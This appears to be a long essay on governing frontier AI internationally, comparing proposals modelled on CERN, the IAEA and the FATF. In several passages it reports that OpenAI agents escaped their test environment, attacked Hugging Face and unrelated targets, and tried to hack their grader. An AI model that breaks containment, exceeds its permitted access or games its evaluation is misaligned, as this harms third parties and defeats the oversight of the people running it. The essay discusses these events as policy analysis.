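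Someone mainly worried about catastrophe might therefore prefer to negotiate limits first. *A CERN for AI is a distraction* argues for this, citing the ozone treaties, in which governments made a political agreement and later strengthened the detailed controls with expert advice. It would support joint development that came with a credible pause.

### What the EU has done

In February 2025, von der Leyen announced a plan for large computing centres, now called AI gigafactories, on what The Decoder describes as a CERN-like model. The Commission opened the competition to build them in July 2026. ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories* reports that there may be up to seven, with up to €10 billion of public money. The Commission expects to choose the winners by early 2027, and construction would start later that year. Abecassis and colleagues had counted on five sites with more than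 100,000 chips each by 2027, so this part of their plan is already late.

The gigafactories would rent or lend computing power to companies, universities and governments, but would not have a shared research programme. Another initiative, the Resource for AI Science in Europe (RAISE), helps scientists in other fields use AI. In October 2026, Nvidia, Google DeepMind, Mistral and others promised it contributions such as models, data and computing time. CERN joined with Mistral to build a large AI model for physics, according to The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research*.

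The EU has also run a competition to build a large model. In June 2026, the Commission chose a consortium called EUROPA to make an open model with more than 400 billion weights that works in all 24 official EU languages (Pala, 2026, *EU supports building large-scale multilingual AI model*). The prize was up to 2.5% of EuroHPC's capacity for a year, according to aicentral's *Sovereign Compute*. Jupiter, the German supercomputer in that network, has 24,000 AI chips. If the whole network were as powerful as three Jupiters, the prize would equal up to 1,800 chips, which could perform about $2.3 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP in a year, roughly the amount used to train GPT-4.

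The nearest thing to a CERN for AI is the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), which France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Finland and Luxembourg launched on December 2, 2026. It seems to have grown out of a plan that France, Germany and the Commission meant to start in the first quarter of 2026. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning* that the funding, site and leadership were still undecided in February 2026. The laboratory is now expected to begin work in the second quarter of 2027.

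Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* describes a plan for member states to form a public consortium that would pool computing power and own a non-profit laboratory. The laboratory would hire researchers, choose projects and share out the computing time. It would work on subjects that are too expensive for a university and too far from a product for most investors, such as models that predict how a physical scene will change. The founders want open science but have not decided how to license the results.

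EFAI has more than €1 billion in resources for its first phase. Private partners, including the American chipmaker AMD, would provide €800 million of this over five years, partly as computing time and engineering help. The seven governments are also considering 100 million hours of AI chip time a year, equal to about 11,400 chips running continuously. Over five years, €1 billion comes to €200 million a year. CERN gets roughly six times that from its members, and the Centre for Future Generations wanted more than €10 billion a year. Abecassis and colleagues projected that a single leading training run would cost $2.8 billion in 2027. EFAI could do useful research on its budget, especially on new methods, but it couldn't use the usual methods to build a model that competes with the largest ones.

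### How CERN works

Seifert's *All sounds good except when you look* traces CERN to a December 1949 speech in which the French physicist Louis de Broglie proposed a multinational laboratory. Twelve European states signed its convention in 1953, which took effect in September 1954. The states wanted to stop their scientists from leaving for the United States and to build accelerators that no European country could afford alone.

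Each member state has one vote in CERN's Council. Contributions depend on national income, so Germany pays about a fifth of the total but has no more votes than Slovakia. The Council decides many questions by simple majority and more important ones by two-thirds. CERN's convention rules out military work and requires CERN to publish its results or make them generally available.

Holger Hoos and Morten Irgens, who lead a confederation of European AI laboratories, say the Commission has borrowed CERN's name without its main features. In *The European Commission is playing with words*, published in Science|Business, they credit CERN's success to a binding treaty, purely public money and stable funding over decades. Each country also appoints a scientist and a political delegate to CERN's Council. Researchers gather at one site and later take what they learned back to their home institutions.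 The gigafactories and the EU's research grants have few of these features.

EFAI comes closer because it would have its own laboratory, but most of its announced resources come from companies and last only five years. The designs compare with CERN like this:

| Organisation | Members | Votes | Money | Results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERN | About 25 states | One per state | Mostly governments, by national income | Open |
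| Centre for Future Generations plan | EU and European Economic Area, plus partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada | Partly by investment | €30–35 billion over three years, public and private | Open unless too dangerous |
| Bridge-power partnership | Countries behind the frontier, not named | For founders to decide | Money, chips, data or staff | For founders to decide |
| EFAI | Seven EU states, open to more | Not announced | Over €1 billion, mostly private | Open science intended, licences undecided |

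The EU has not copied CERN, as Hoos and Irgens say, but that doesn't mean it should. CERN's rules suit a laboratory whose discoveries are hard to sell or misuse. Scientists in molecular biology and astronomy have successfully copied its model, as Chatham House notes, but their fields also have a long tradition of open research.

### When the results are valuable

CERN's members had little reason to fight over who owned the Higgs boson, a particle its physicists found in 2012, because nobody can sell it. Members do get practical benefits from CERN's research, but these arrive slowly and are open to everyone. CERN (2026) reports that most of the patents citing its publications are in electrical engineering and chemistry.

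CERN released the World Wide Web's software to the public for free in 1993. The whole world benefited, but American companies built most of the largest businesses on it. An institute that published its best AI methods would probably help American companies in the same way, because they have far more chips to use them on. That would be a success if the institute's purpose is safety, but not if its purpose is European sovereignty, because it would have paid for its rivals' research.

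Equal votes are also harder to accept when the results are valuable. A government that paid a fifth of the cost of a commercially important model would want more than one vote in 25 on who could use it. Petropoulos and colleagues suggest weighted voting, which would help, but it would give small countries less reason to believe the institute belonged to them.

### When publishing is dangerous

CERN could exclude military work because governments did their weapons research elsewhere and its physics was of little direct use for building bombs. An AI institute would have as much trouble separating civilian from military uses as MacAskill's coalition would. Abecassis and colleagues don't try to separate them, and they list stronger armed forces among the benefits of their partnership.

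Petropoulos and colleagues would have the institute publish its models freely at first. Once models became too dangerous to publish, it would license their weights to trusted companies. Eventually, customers could use the most dangerous models only on the institute's own computers. This rule is reasonable for finished models, but, as with MAGIC, it would often not settle which research methods to publish.

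Secrecy would also reduce what countries gain from sending scientists to the institute. One of CERN's best features is that visiting physicists can tell everyone at home what they learned there, but scientists from the institute's secure site would have to keep quiet about much of their work. The less sensitive programmes could still work like CERN, which is a good reason to keep as much safety research as possible in them.

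### When companies are already ahead

CERN also started behind richer rivals, and it caught up quickly. In late 1959 it switched on what was briefly the world's most powerful accelerator. Physicists at its main competitor, the American laboratory Brookhaven, had helped in 1952 by telling visitors from CERN about a new way to focus particle beams, which allowed a much more powerful machine for about the same money. OpenAI and Anthropic would be unlikely to share a similar advance with a European competitor.

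Having the best accelerator wasn't enough for CERN to lead in discoveries either. Brookhaven's accelerator started a few months after CERN's, and its users made several of the most important discoveries of the following years. CERN's first Nobel Prize for a discovery came only in 1984. That delay was acceptable in physics because particles don't change while scientists look for them, but a frontier AI model may be out of date within a year.

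CERN's accelerators also stay useful for far longer than AI chips. The machine from 1959 still feeds particles into the newer ones. By contrast, Abecassis and colleagues project that the cost of the leading computing cluster will rise by a factor of 1.9 each year, from $3 billion in 2025. After $t$ years it would be

$$3 \times 1.9^{\,t} \text{ billion dollars.}$$

This gives about $21 billion in 2028 and $39 billion in 2029. The Centre for Future Generations would spend €25 billion (about $27 billion) on data centres, which could match the leading cluster of 2028 but not that of 2029. Abecassis and colleagues warn that these projections are unreliable, and some of the forecasts they cite are much higher. A company might also own several such clusters.

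Both proposals try to avoid this problem by finding better methods instead of matching rivals' spending. They cite DeepSeek, a Chinese company that came close to the frontier with relatively little money. This could work, and governments can afford to support unusual ideas for longer than most investors. But richer companies can copy a published method and run it on more chips. The strategy is more convincing for an institute that aims to make AI reliable, because such an institute could succeed without the largest model.

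### ITER and the cost of building together

ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in southern France, shows how far a research project shared by governments can run over budget and behind schedule. The EU, the United States, Russia, China, India, Japan and South Korea signed the agreement to build it in 2006. They expected construction to cost about €5 billion and the reactor to start in 2016. By 2016 the estimate was around €20 billion, and a new schedule in 2024 added another €5 billion and moved the start of research to 2034.

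Much of the trouble comes from the difficulty of fusion itself, and the pandemic caused further delays. But the members added to it by contributing mostly parts instead of money, so that their own industries would learn how to make them. South Korea and Europe each built sections of the same steel chamber, and engineers later had to repair some sections whose edges were too uneven to weld together as planned.

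CERN's largest accelerator, the Large Hadron Collider, went better. Its managers planned to finish it in 2005 and first sent protons around it in 2008. Member countries mostly paid cash to a laboratory that already had experienced staff and clear authority over the design, although some non-member countries contributed parts.

A data centre is much easier to build than a fusion reactor, and companies regularly finish one in a year or two, so the comparison with ITER applies mainly to contributions in kind. Abecassis and colleagues suggest allowing these, and EFAI's governments plan to contribute computing time on their own machines. Libnanews points out that the value of this time will depend on which machines they offer and whether researchers can use enough chips together for the largest experiments. Eleven thousand chips in one building can train a much larger model than the same number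 spread across seven countries with different software and waiting lists.

Delay would also do more damage in AI than in fusion. ITER will still be useful in 2034 if nobody has built a better reactor by then. Abecassis and colleagues expect the cost of a leading training run to grow by a factor of 2.4 each year, so an institute that opened two years late would need almost six times as much money to train a leading model. This favours cash contributions and a single manager with the power to spend them, even if some members get fewer contracts at home.

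## An inspection or standards agency that does no research

An agency that only wrote rules and checked whether developers followed them would avoid most of these costs because it wouldn't need a laboratory or large numbers of chips. The IAEA, the usual model for such an agency, spends roughly €150 million a year on nuclear inspections, which is less than even EFAI's expected budget.

Such an agency would also require much less of governments than MAGIC or a moratorium would. Companies could keep building and selling AI if they tested their models, kept them secure and reported accidents. Common rules would still reduce the pressure on developers to race, because no company would lose customers by spending months on safety tests if its rivals had to do the same.

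The main weakness is that AI would keep getting more capable, so the agency would help only if tests and security kept up. People who think nobody can control a superintelligence would see little value in inspecting the companies building one. Inspection would also be harder than under a monopoly, as the Acheson-Lilienthal report warned about uranium mines. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) likewise expected a monopoly to need less invasive monitoring, but thought it too soon to tell whether a monopoly, inspections or an effort to stop the technology spreading was most feasible.

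Three of OpenAI's founders, including Sam Altman, proposed an "IAEA for superintelligence efforts" in spring 2023, and Guterres soon supported the idea. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that the search for a single institution had faded within a year, and argues that AI's problems are too varied and its politics too complicated for one body. The idea returned in 2026, after about 1,200 OpenAI agents escaped their tests and attacked Hugging Face.

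### What leaders and scientists asked for in 2026

On September 21, 2026, the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, launched a joint statement at the UN. The Office of the President of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives the text and lists the 22 original signatories. They were Ursula von der Leyen and 21 leaders and foreign ministers from 20 countries: Norway, Finland, Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign at the launch. More than 30 leaders had endorsed the statement by late October, according to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026).

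The signatories made three demands:

- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols. These should include mandatory testing before release and evaluation by independent experts with enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. They should also ensure that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
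- UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

The third demand is the most ambitious, but it requires little of anyone. According to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, the statement is not binding and does not specify the thresholds. It also leaves open what states would do once they had met. The first demand is odd because companies can't make a test mandatory for their competitors. Only governments can do that, and the governments of the two leading AI countries had not signed.

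Støre compared the proposed institution to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). Stubb told Politico that he would personally prefer a similar body within the UN, but wants to keep other options open so that nobody rejects the idea just because the UN is involved. DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*, which relays the interview, interprets this as a reference to President Trump's dislike of the UN. Støre hoped that the G7 and G20 would take up the matter because they are more focused. Guterres welcomed the initiative, and in November he urged countries to establish safeguards within a year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026).

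Testing before release would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI's agents escaped during a test. In October more than 400 scientists from 34 countries addressed this problem in an open letter. They included Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook. They recommended, as quoted in dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet*, that organisations that develop, test or deploy models capable of cyberattacks immediately adopt reliable containment, and at first keep those models off outside networks by default. They also recommended that governments and experts help create an international body to set standards for safely giving such models more access. Developers would have to report containment failures to this body, which would record them and eventually publish them.

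Taken literally, the first recommendation would disconnect many existing products, because the best models can find software flaws and people use them to search the web. A company that followed it when its competitors did not would lose a lot of business. That may be why the scientists want common standards for reconnecting models and consider voluntary commitments inadequate.

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign the letter. He has argued that the recent incidents mainly reflect engineering failures and not a threat to humanity's existence, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*. The letter is partly consistent with his view, since it attributes some of the incidents to lapses in ordinary cybersecurity. But a register of incidents would be useful even if LeCun is completely right. Many aviation accidents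 also have ordinary engineering causes, and Toby Walsh, an AI researcher who signed the letter, told the Australian broadcaster ABC that the whole aviation industry learns from accident investigations (Arab48, 2026).

An international agency would also need access to the models. CNA reports that the Trump administration had blocked American laboratories from giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access for safety tests, and lifted the block only two days before the scientists published their letter. A government that can shut out a close ally's experts can probably also shut out an agency's inspectors, unless it has committed to admitting them.

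### Standards without a treaty

Robert Trager, who co-directs Oxford University's AI governance programme, does not expect the United States and China to agree soon on a binding treaty on the pace of AI development. In *Foreign Affairs*, Trager (2026) proposes an organisation that would judge governments instead of inspecting companies. He thinks governments could set it up within months.

His main model is the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets rules against money laundering. The G7 created it in 1989 with a short paragraph in a summit declaration. It has grown from 16 members to 40, and about 200 countries and territories have committed to its standards. It reviews whether each government has suitable laws and regulators, but doesn't send inspectors into banks. It puts governments that fall short on a "grey list" or, in the worst cases, a "black list".

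An AI standards body could work in the same way:

1. Governments announce the body at a summit, so no parliament has to ratify a treaty.
2. Its members agree on standards. These might ban models that pose serious biological risks, require outside safety tests, and allow AI to develop its successors only under strict supervision.
3. Each government writes the standards into its own law, which is what makes them binding on companies.
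4. The body reviews those laws, certifies the governments that meet the standards and lists those that don't.
5. Members refuse to buy AI products from listed countries or to sell them chips, cloud computing and the most capable models.

Trager, Harack and Reuel (2023) described an earlier version of this plan and added that a country might have to apply the trade restrictions itself to be certified. A country that kept trading with an uncertified one would then risk losing its own certification.

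A country would have a reason to comply if

$$m v > c,$$

where $v$ is the yearly value of its foreign trade in AI, $m$ is the share of that trade it does with members, and $c$ is the yearly cost of complying. If a country has 10 billion dollars of AI trade and compliance would cost it 2 billion, it should comply once members account for more than a fifth of its trade. Each new member raises $m$ for everyone still outside, so the first few members are the hardest to get.

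This has worked in finance. The IMF economists Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated in 2021 that being on the grey list reduces the capital flowing into a country by 7.6% of GDP on average. Similarly, in aviation, the United States checks whether other governments supervise their airlines to international standards. Airlines from countries that fail can't add routes to American cities, a restriction that applied to Mexican airlines from 2021 to 2023.

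Standards can also spread without penalties. In June 2026 Altman suggested to G7 leaders a forum, possibly led by the United States, that would set standards for advanced models. According to Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models*, Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney likened it to the Financial Stability Board, which he used to chair and which the G20 set up after the financial crisis. Canada has since discussed a "technology stability board" with other G7 countries, according to Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*. The board would evaluate models before release, but as of late September nobody had launched it.

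The FSB's recommendations are not legally binding, but the people who write them include national regulators, who can enforce them in their own countries. Mondaq's *The FSB’s Sound Practices For Responsible AI Adoption* predicts that the board's 12 recommended practices for banks that use AI will influence supervisors in this way. The board can also revise its advice quickly. In July 2026 it told banks to treat AI systems as "synthetic employees", and by October it had withdrawn that advice, according to PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026). This speed is an advantage over a treaty, which usually takes years to amend, because AI changes so fast.

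### What could go wrong with the financial model

Trager says compliance would be easy to verify because laws are public. Anyone can check whether US law requires companies to report AI incidents, but it's much harder to know whether the companies do. The FATF, which has the same problem, found in 2022 that 76% of countries had satisfactorily put its recommendations into law, up from 36% in 2012, but that many still weren't enforcing those laws effectively.

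Trager would get some of the information about companies from businesses that rent out computing power. *"Сив списък" за AI като при прането на пари*, a Bulgarian summary of his article, explains that these businesses would look for and report violations by their customers, as banks do. They would lose few customers by reporting if competitors in every member country had to do the same. But developers that own their data centres would have to police themselves, as with MAGIC's limits. A bank also has records of who paid whom, whereas a cloud company may see that a customer is using 10,000 chips without knowing what the resulting model can do.

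A bigger difference is that the United States supported the FATF from the start. Banks avoid blacklisted countries largely because they fear American fines and the loss of access to dollars. Trager estimates that the United States and China have more than four fifths of the world's AI computing power. If those two countries stayed out, the members would have to threaten the countries whose AI they most wanted to buy. The members would still have some leverage from large markets such as Europe, India, Japan and the Gulf states, and from the chip suppliers that MacAskill's coalition also relies on. PYMNTS reports that Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr also want such countries to require safety tests and audits for access to their markets. But the United States could retaliate. In June 2026 it cut off foreign access to two of Anthropic's models because of security concerns, according to Semafor.

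To attract the United States and China, Trager would give them permanent seats in a core group that decides by consensus. He says they would still have to follow the rules, but either could block a decision to list it. FATF also decides by consensus. Its members suspended Russia in 2023 after it invaded Ukraine, but could not agree to Ukraine's requests to blacklist it. So the body might be good at improving regulation in medium-sized countries but much weaker against the United States and China, the two countries that matter most.

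Trager accepts that his plan could not match nuclear inspections or uncover a secret government programme. He presents it as preparation for a register of computing power and, later, a stronger organisation with a treaty. The plan seems reasonable if governments can start it quickly, and the precedents are encouraging. A former OECD official points out in IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge* that governments created the FATF and the International Energy Agency without waiting for a perfect institutional fit.

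### How the IAEA works

President Eisenhower proposed an international atomic agency in December 1953, and the IAEA's statute took effect in July 1957. Governments had by then given up on the Acheson-Lilienthal plan for international ownership. The new agency would help countries use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes and check that they didn't use this help to make weapons.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, obliges most countries to accept IAEA inspections of all their nuclear material. Joining the IAEA does not itself create this obligation. Each party to the treaty without nuclear weapons must sign a separate safeguards agreement with the IAEA. The United States, Russia, Britain, France and China may keep their weapons under the treaty, and they let the IAEA inspect only civilian sites that they volunteer. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty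 and accept inspections only at particular sites.

Under a full safeguards agreement, a country declares all its nuclear material and the places that hold it. Inspectors visit, compare the operators' records with their own measurements, and install seals and cameras to show whether anyone has moved anything since the last visit. For each part of a site, they then work out how much material is missing:

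$$M = I_0 + R - S - I_1,$$

where $I_0$ is the stock at the start of the period, $R$ is what came in, $S$ is what went out and $I_1$ is the stock at the end.

The agency has traditionally used these figures to decide how much missing material matters and how quickly inspectors should notice:

| Material | Roughly enough for one bomb | Target for noticing a loss |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | One month |
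| Plutonium in used reactor fuel | 8 kg | Three months |
| Highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | One month |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | One year |

Measurements are never exact, so $M$ is rarely zero even when nobody has taken anything. Suppose a plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and the error in $M$ has a standard deviation of 1% of that, or 80 kg. If inspectors accept a false alarm 5% of the time, they would miss a loss of 200 kg, enough for 25 bombs, about one time in five. That's why the agency checks such plants more often and doesn't rely on accounting alone.

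Accounting also can't find material that a country never declared. In 1997 the IAEA adopted a model Additional Protocol to help with this, and about 140 countries now have one in force. These countries must declare more, including uranium mines, relevant research and the manufacture of equipment such as centrifuges. Inspectors can visit more places, usually with 24 hours' notice, and take samples of dust that may contain traces of secret work. Countries can refuse to sign the protocol without breaking the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

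If inspectors find a violation, the IAEA's director general reports it to the Board of Governors, which has 35 member countries. The outgoing board chooses 13 of them, mostly for their advanced nuclear technology, and the conference of all members elects the other 22. No country has a veto on the board, and a simple majority can find a country in non-compliance. The board then tells the country to correct the violation and reports it to the UN Security Council. It can also cut off the agency's technical help to the country. Only the Security Council, where the five permanent members have vetoes, can order sanctions that bind every UN member.

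### Iraq, North Korea and Iran

Before 1991, inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared sites and reported nothing seriously wrong. After the Gulf War, inspectors with much wider powers from the Security Council found a large secret weapons programme. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, in buildings close to those inspectors had been visiting. After invading Kuwait in 1990, Iraq had also begun a rushed effort to make a bomb from the reactor fuel that the IAEA was checking, and hoped to finish before anyone could respond. The Additional Protocol was largely a response to these discoveries.

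The IAEA did better at detecting North Korea's violations. In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated plutonium once, producing less than 100 grams. The agency's samples showed it had done so more than once. North Korea refused to let inspectors visit two suspected waste sites, and in April 1993 the agency's board reported it to the Security Council, where China opposed sanctions. A deal with the United States froze North Korea's plutonium production from 1994 until 2002. North Korea then expelled the inspectors, announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003, and tested a bomb in 2006. The Security Council imposed its first sanctions over the nuclear programme only after that test, 13 years after the board's report.

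In 2002, an exiled Iranian opposition group publicly revealed a secret enrichment site at Natanz. The IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005, and the Security Council imposed sanctions 15 months later. A 2015 agreement gave inspectors unusually good access, and they repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to its main limits. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran began exceeding the limits the following year. By June 2025, the IAEA estimated that Iran had more than 400 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, close to weapons grade. The board again found Iran in non-compliance on June 12, and Israel attacked the next day. Iran then suspended cooperation, and inspectors could no longer say where all the uranium was.

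These cases are the IAEA's worst and make it look less effective than it is. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that as many as 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Alliances, cost and pressure from the superpowers explain much of this, but inspections probably helped by giving governments some confidence that their neighbours weren't building bombs. When the system failed, it was mostly because inspectors couldn't look in the right place or governments didn't agree on how to respond to their findings. An AI agency could have both problems and less time to deal with them. Fifteen months from a finding to sanctions might be acceptable when a country needs years to build a bomb, but it is more than twice the lead that some estimates give American AI developers over Chinese ones.

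### How well the comparison with nuclear inspections holds

Chips are in some ways easier to track than plutonium. An inspector can count them exactly, and their supply chain has only a few chokepoints, as Continuations, a technology blog, also notes. But chips are far more common than plutonium and have many legitimate uses. If the world had 10 million advanced AI chips and an agency lost track of 1%, the missing chips could perform about $10^{26}$ FLOP in a month, five times the estimated amount used to train GPT-4. Inspectors can also know where a chip is without knowing much about how it is being used. A reactor operator has to remove plutonium to make a bomb from it, while a data centre operator can switch from answering customers' questions to training a dangerous model without moving any hardware.

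The amount of computing power that matters for AI is also much less stable than the amount of plutonium that matters for weapons. Eight kilograms of plutonium is as dangerous today as it was in 1970. If plutonium became three times as effective each year, as computing power in AI training does, the IAEA would have to look for 8 kg this year and 0.3 kg three years from now. An agency that sets standards could cope with this better than one that enforces a compute threshold, because it could test what models can do and update its rules.

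Another common objection is that nuclear weapons were government programmes with identifiable facilities, while private companies develop AI on commercial infrastructure around the world. Wagman cites this difference in Fortune (2026) as a reason to copy financial regulation instead. The objection seems overstated. Iraq's facilities were not easy to identify, and the IAEA already inspects private companies, such as Japan's electricity firms, because their governments have agreed to it. Private ownership still makes inspections more sensitive, since an inspector could pass a new training method worth billions of dollars to a competitor.

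An agency modelled more closely on the IAEA would have a worse problem, because the IAEA's full inspections apply to countries that have renounced nuclear weapons, and the recognised nuclear powers are mostly exempt. An AI agency with the same exemption would inspect Finland and Kenya but not the United States or China, where nearly all the most powerful models are made. The AI agency would therefore need inspection rights in the leading countries that the IAEA has never had in the nuclear powers.

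Countries without nuclear weapons accepted this inequality partly because the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises their right to peaceful nuclear technology, and the nuclear powers promised to share it and to work towards disarmament. Trager likewise wants to reward countries that follow his standards with advanced models, computing power and trade agreements. These rewards could attract countries, but sharing a dangerous technology for peaceful purposes has gone wrong before. India made the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974, in a reactor that Canada had supplied on condition that India use it peacefully.

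AI developers could reduce this risk by letting other countries use models over the internet without giving them the weights. A supplier can withdraw that kind of access after a violation, which it can't easily do with a reactor. But it could also withdraw access for reasons unrelated to safety, so countries would probably want a guarantee of access for as long as they followed the rules.

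## The case against a central international body

Some opponents of a central body accept that AI could be catastrophic but think one organisation would handle it worse than several companies and governments. Others think the danger is too small to justify a treaty. Most of their arguments apply to a laboratory with a monopoly or to a long moratorium, and few apply to an inspection agency.

### Capture

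A monopoly laboratory would control the most powerful AI and help enforce the ban on everyone else's. Its managers, its host country or a group of its members might take it over. Whoever did so would have both powers, and no competitor could build an AI to resist them. A halt avoids most of this danger because it leaves no superintelligence to seize, though governments could still abuse the powers they used to enforce it, as Scher and colleagues concede.

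Leaving AI to companies may not keep power dispersed either. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) prefers companies to an international project, but he expects them to become targets for nationalisation. They might make enormous profits, become essential to national security and be blamed for mass unemployment, while employing too few people to have many defenders. If the US government then took over the leading company, it would hold the kind of monopoly that opponents of an international body had wanted to prevent.

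### Slowness

Bostrom points out that no international organisation runs a frontier AI project. He thinks an AI agency like the IAEA could take many years or decades to develop, and that a project with staff from nearly 200 countries would struggle to keep secrets. Amodei also describes political institutions as slow, comparing them in *Policy on the AI Exponential* to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello.

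Slow decisions would harm a laboratory much more than a ban, because a laboratory has to keep choosing what to train next, while a compute limit can stay in force for a year without further decisions. Companies would also lose some of their speed if governments supervised them properly. Bostrom compares a rapid transition to AGI to a military campaign, which needs commanders who can use their judgment because nobody can write regulations fast enough. He therefore suggests that officials might have to work inside the company, or even run it as a public-private partnership. The company would then often have to wait for them.

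### The cost of delayed benefits

Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. A halt to advanced AI development would cause more deaths like this by delaying cures, and a rough calculation shows how much it would have to reduce risk to make up for them.

Suppose advanced AI would prevent $D$ deaths a year, and a halt delays it by $t$ years. If we count only the $N$ people alive today, and count every life equally, the halt saves more lives than it costs if it reduces the chance of extinction by more than

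$$\frac{D\,t}{N}.$$

About 60 million people die each year. Suppose AI would prevent 20 million of those deaths. In a world of about 8 billion people, a one-year halt would then have to reduce the risk of extinction by 0.25 percentage points to save as many lives as it loses, and a 20-year halt would have to reduce it by five points. If the risk is near the 10% that Scher and colleagues use, the objection is therefore weak against a short pause but much more serious against a halt lasting decades, which would have to remove half of that risk. Someone who also cares about future generations would accept a longer delay, because extinction would prevent those generations from existing.

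People could also keep using existing AI during a halt, as the MIRI draft allows. *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, an article by researchers in Mint, describes a "hardwired pause" that they think could last a decade or more. Factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and switch to chips that can only run approved models, some with a model's weights built into the circuits. Researchers might still use the older kind of chip in internationally governed "scientific preserves". The pause would keep the benefits that existing models can provide but delay any that need better models. Nobody knows how many of the cures Amodei hopes for need better models.

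### Mistakes that rivals would catch

Competing developers may notice mistakes that a single laboratory would miss. If each of five teams has an independent 40% chance of spotting a flaw, the chance that all five miss it is $0.6^5$, or about 8%, compared with 60% for one team. Amodei adds that companies can make each other safer through a "Race to the Top", in which they adopt one another's published safety methods and compete for researchers who care about safety. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in those practices.

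However, the five teams in the calculation share no blind spots, whereas real developers hire from the same pool of people and train their models in similar ways. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Amodei wrote that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes a different objection, that Anthropic races towards superintelligence to set a good example and so encourages others to race too.

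An international body could get much of the benefit of competition by funding several teams, as in the network of fewer than ten laboratories that Hausenloy and colleagues suggest. It could also require the teams to examine each other's models before anyone used them. Companies have less reason to allow this because it would reveal their methods to competitors.

### Whether the danger is exaggerated

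Yann LeCun thinks the recent incidents were mainly engineering failures. This fits his long-standing comparison of AI to the jet engine, which engineers made reliable through years of testing and repair, without first proving it safe. If he is right, a treaty against superintelligence is a burdensome way to deal with problems that better engineering would solve.

Bad engineering explains how OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment, but it doesn't fully explain what they did next. According to Amodei, they attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group's success and tried to hack the system that graded them. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same tendencies could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That is his guess, and even this outcome would be very far from extinction.

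LeCun's comparison holds if AI failures get worse gradually, so that each one teaches developers how to avoid the next, but not if the first very serious failure is irreversible. Engineers could learn from plane crashes because each crash killed only a tiny fraction of humanity.

Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, take a position between LeCun's and Amodei's. They see good evidence that AI is getting closer to automating AI research, but are less sure how much this would speed up progress or whether it would create severe risks. They aren't sure that slowing down is worth the downsides, and they worry about creating a regulator that could concentrate power in a few companies. They recommend that the US government decide in advance at what point automated research would become too dangerous. If AI passed that point, the government would give companies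 incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to making automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI.

### Open Global Investment

Bostrom's alternative is close to what already exists. One or more companies would build AGI, investors anywhere could buy shares in them, and the host country, probably the United States, would regulate them. He doesn't claim great confidence in the plan, and developed it so that people could compare it with the others.

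His most detailed example has a single leading company:

- Anyone could buy its shares, including governments and citizens of rival countries such as China, perhaps up to a limit of 20% per country.
- Friendly governments could help it get ahead through subsidies, or by restricting its competitors' access to chips.
- The US government would promise not to nationalise it, impose punitive taxes or force foreigners to sell their shares.
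- The company would put many of its data centres abroad to make it harder for any government to seize them all.

Bostrom gives three reasons for preferring this plan. Property law is old and well tested, while a new treaty organisation would be an experiment. Powerful people and governments that owned shares would want to protect the company's independence, and rival countries would have less reason to race because they would share in its profits. The plan could also start immediately, which matters most if AGI is only a few years away. A CERN or Intelsat for AI would first need an agreement, money, staff and a security system, and a company might build AGI before the new body was ready.

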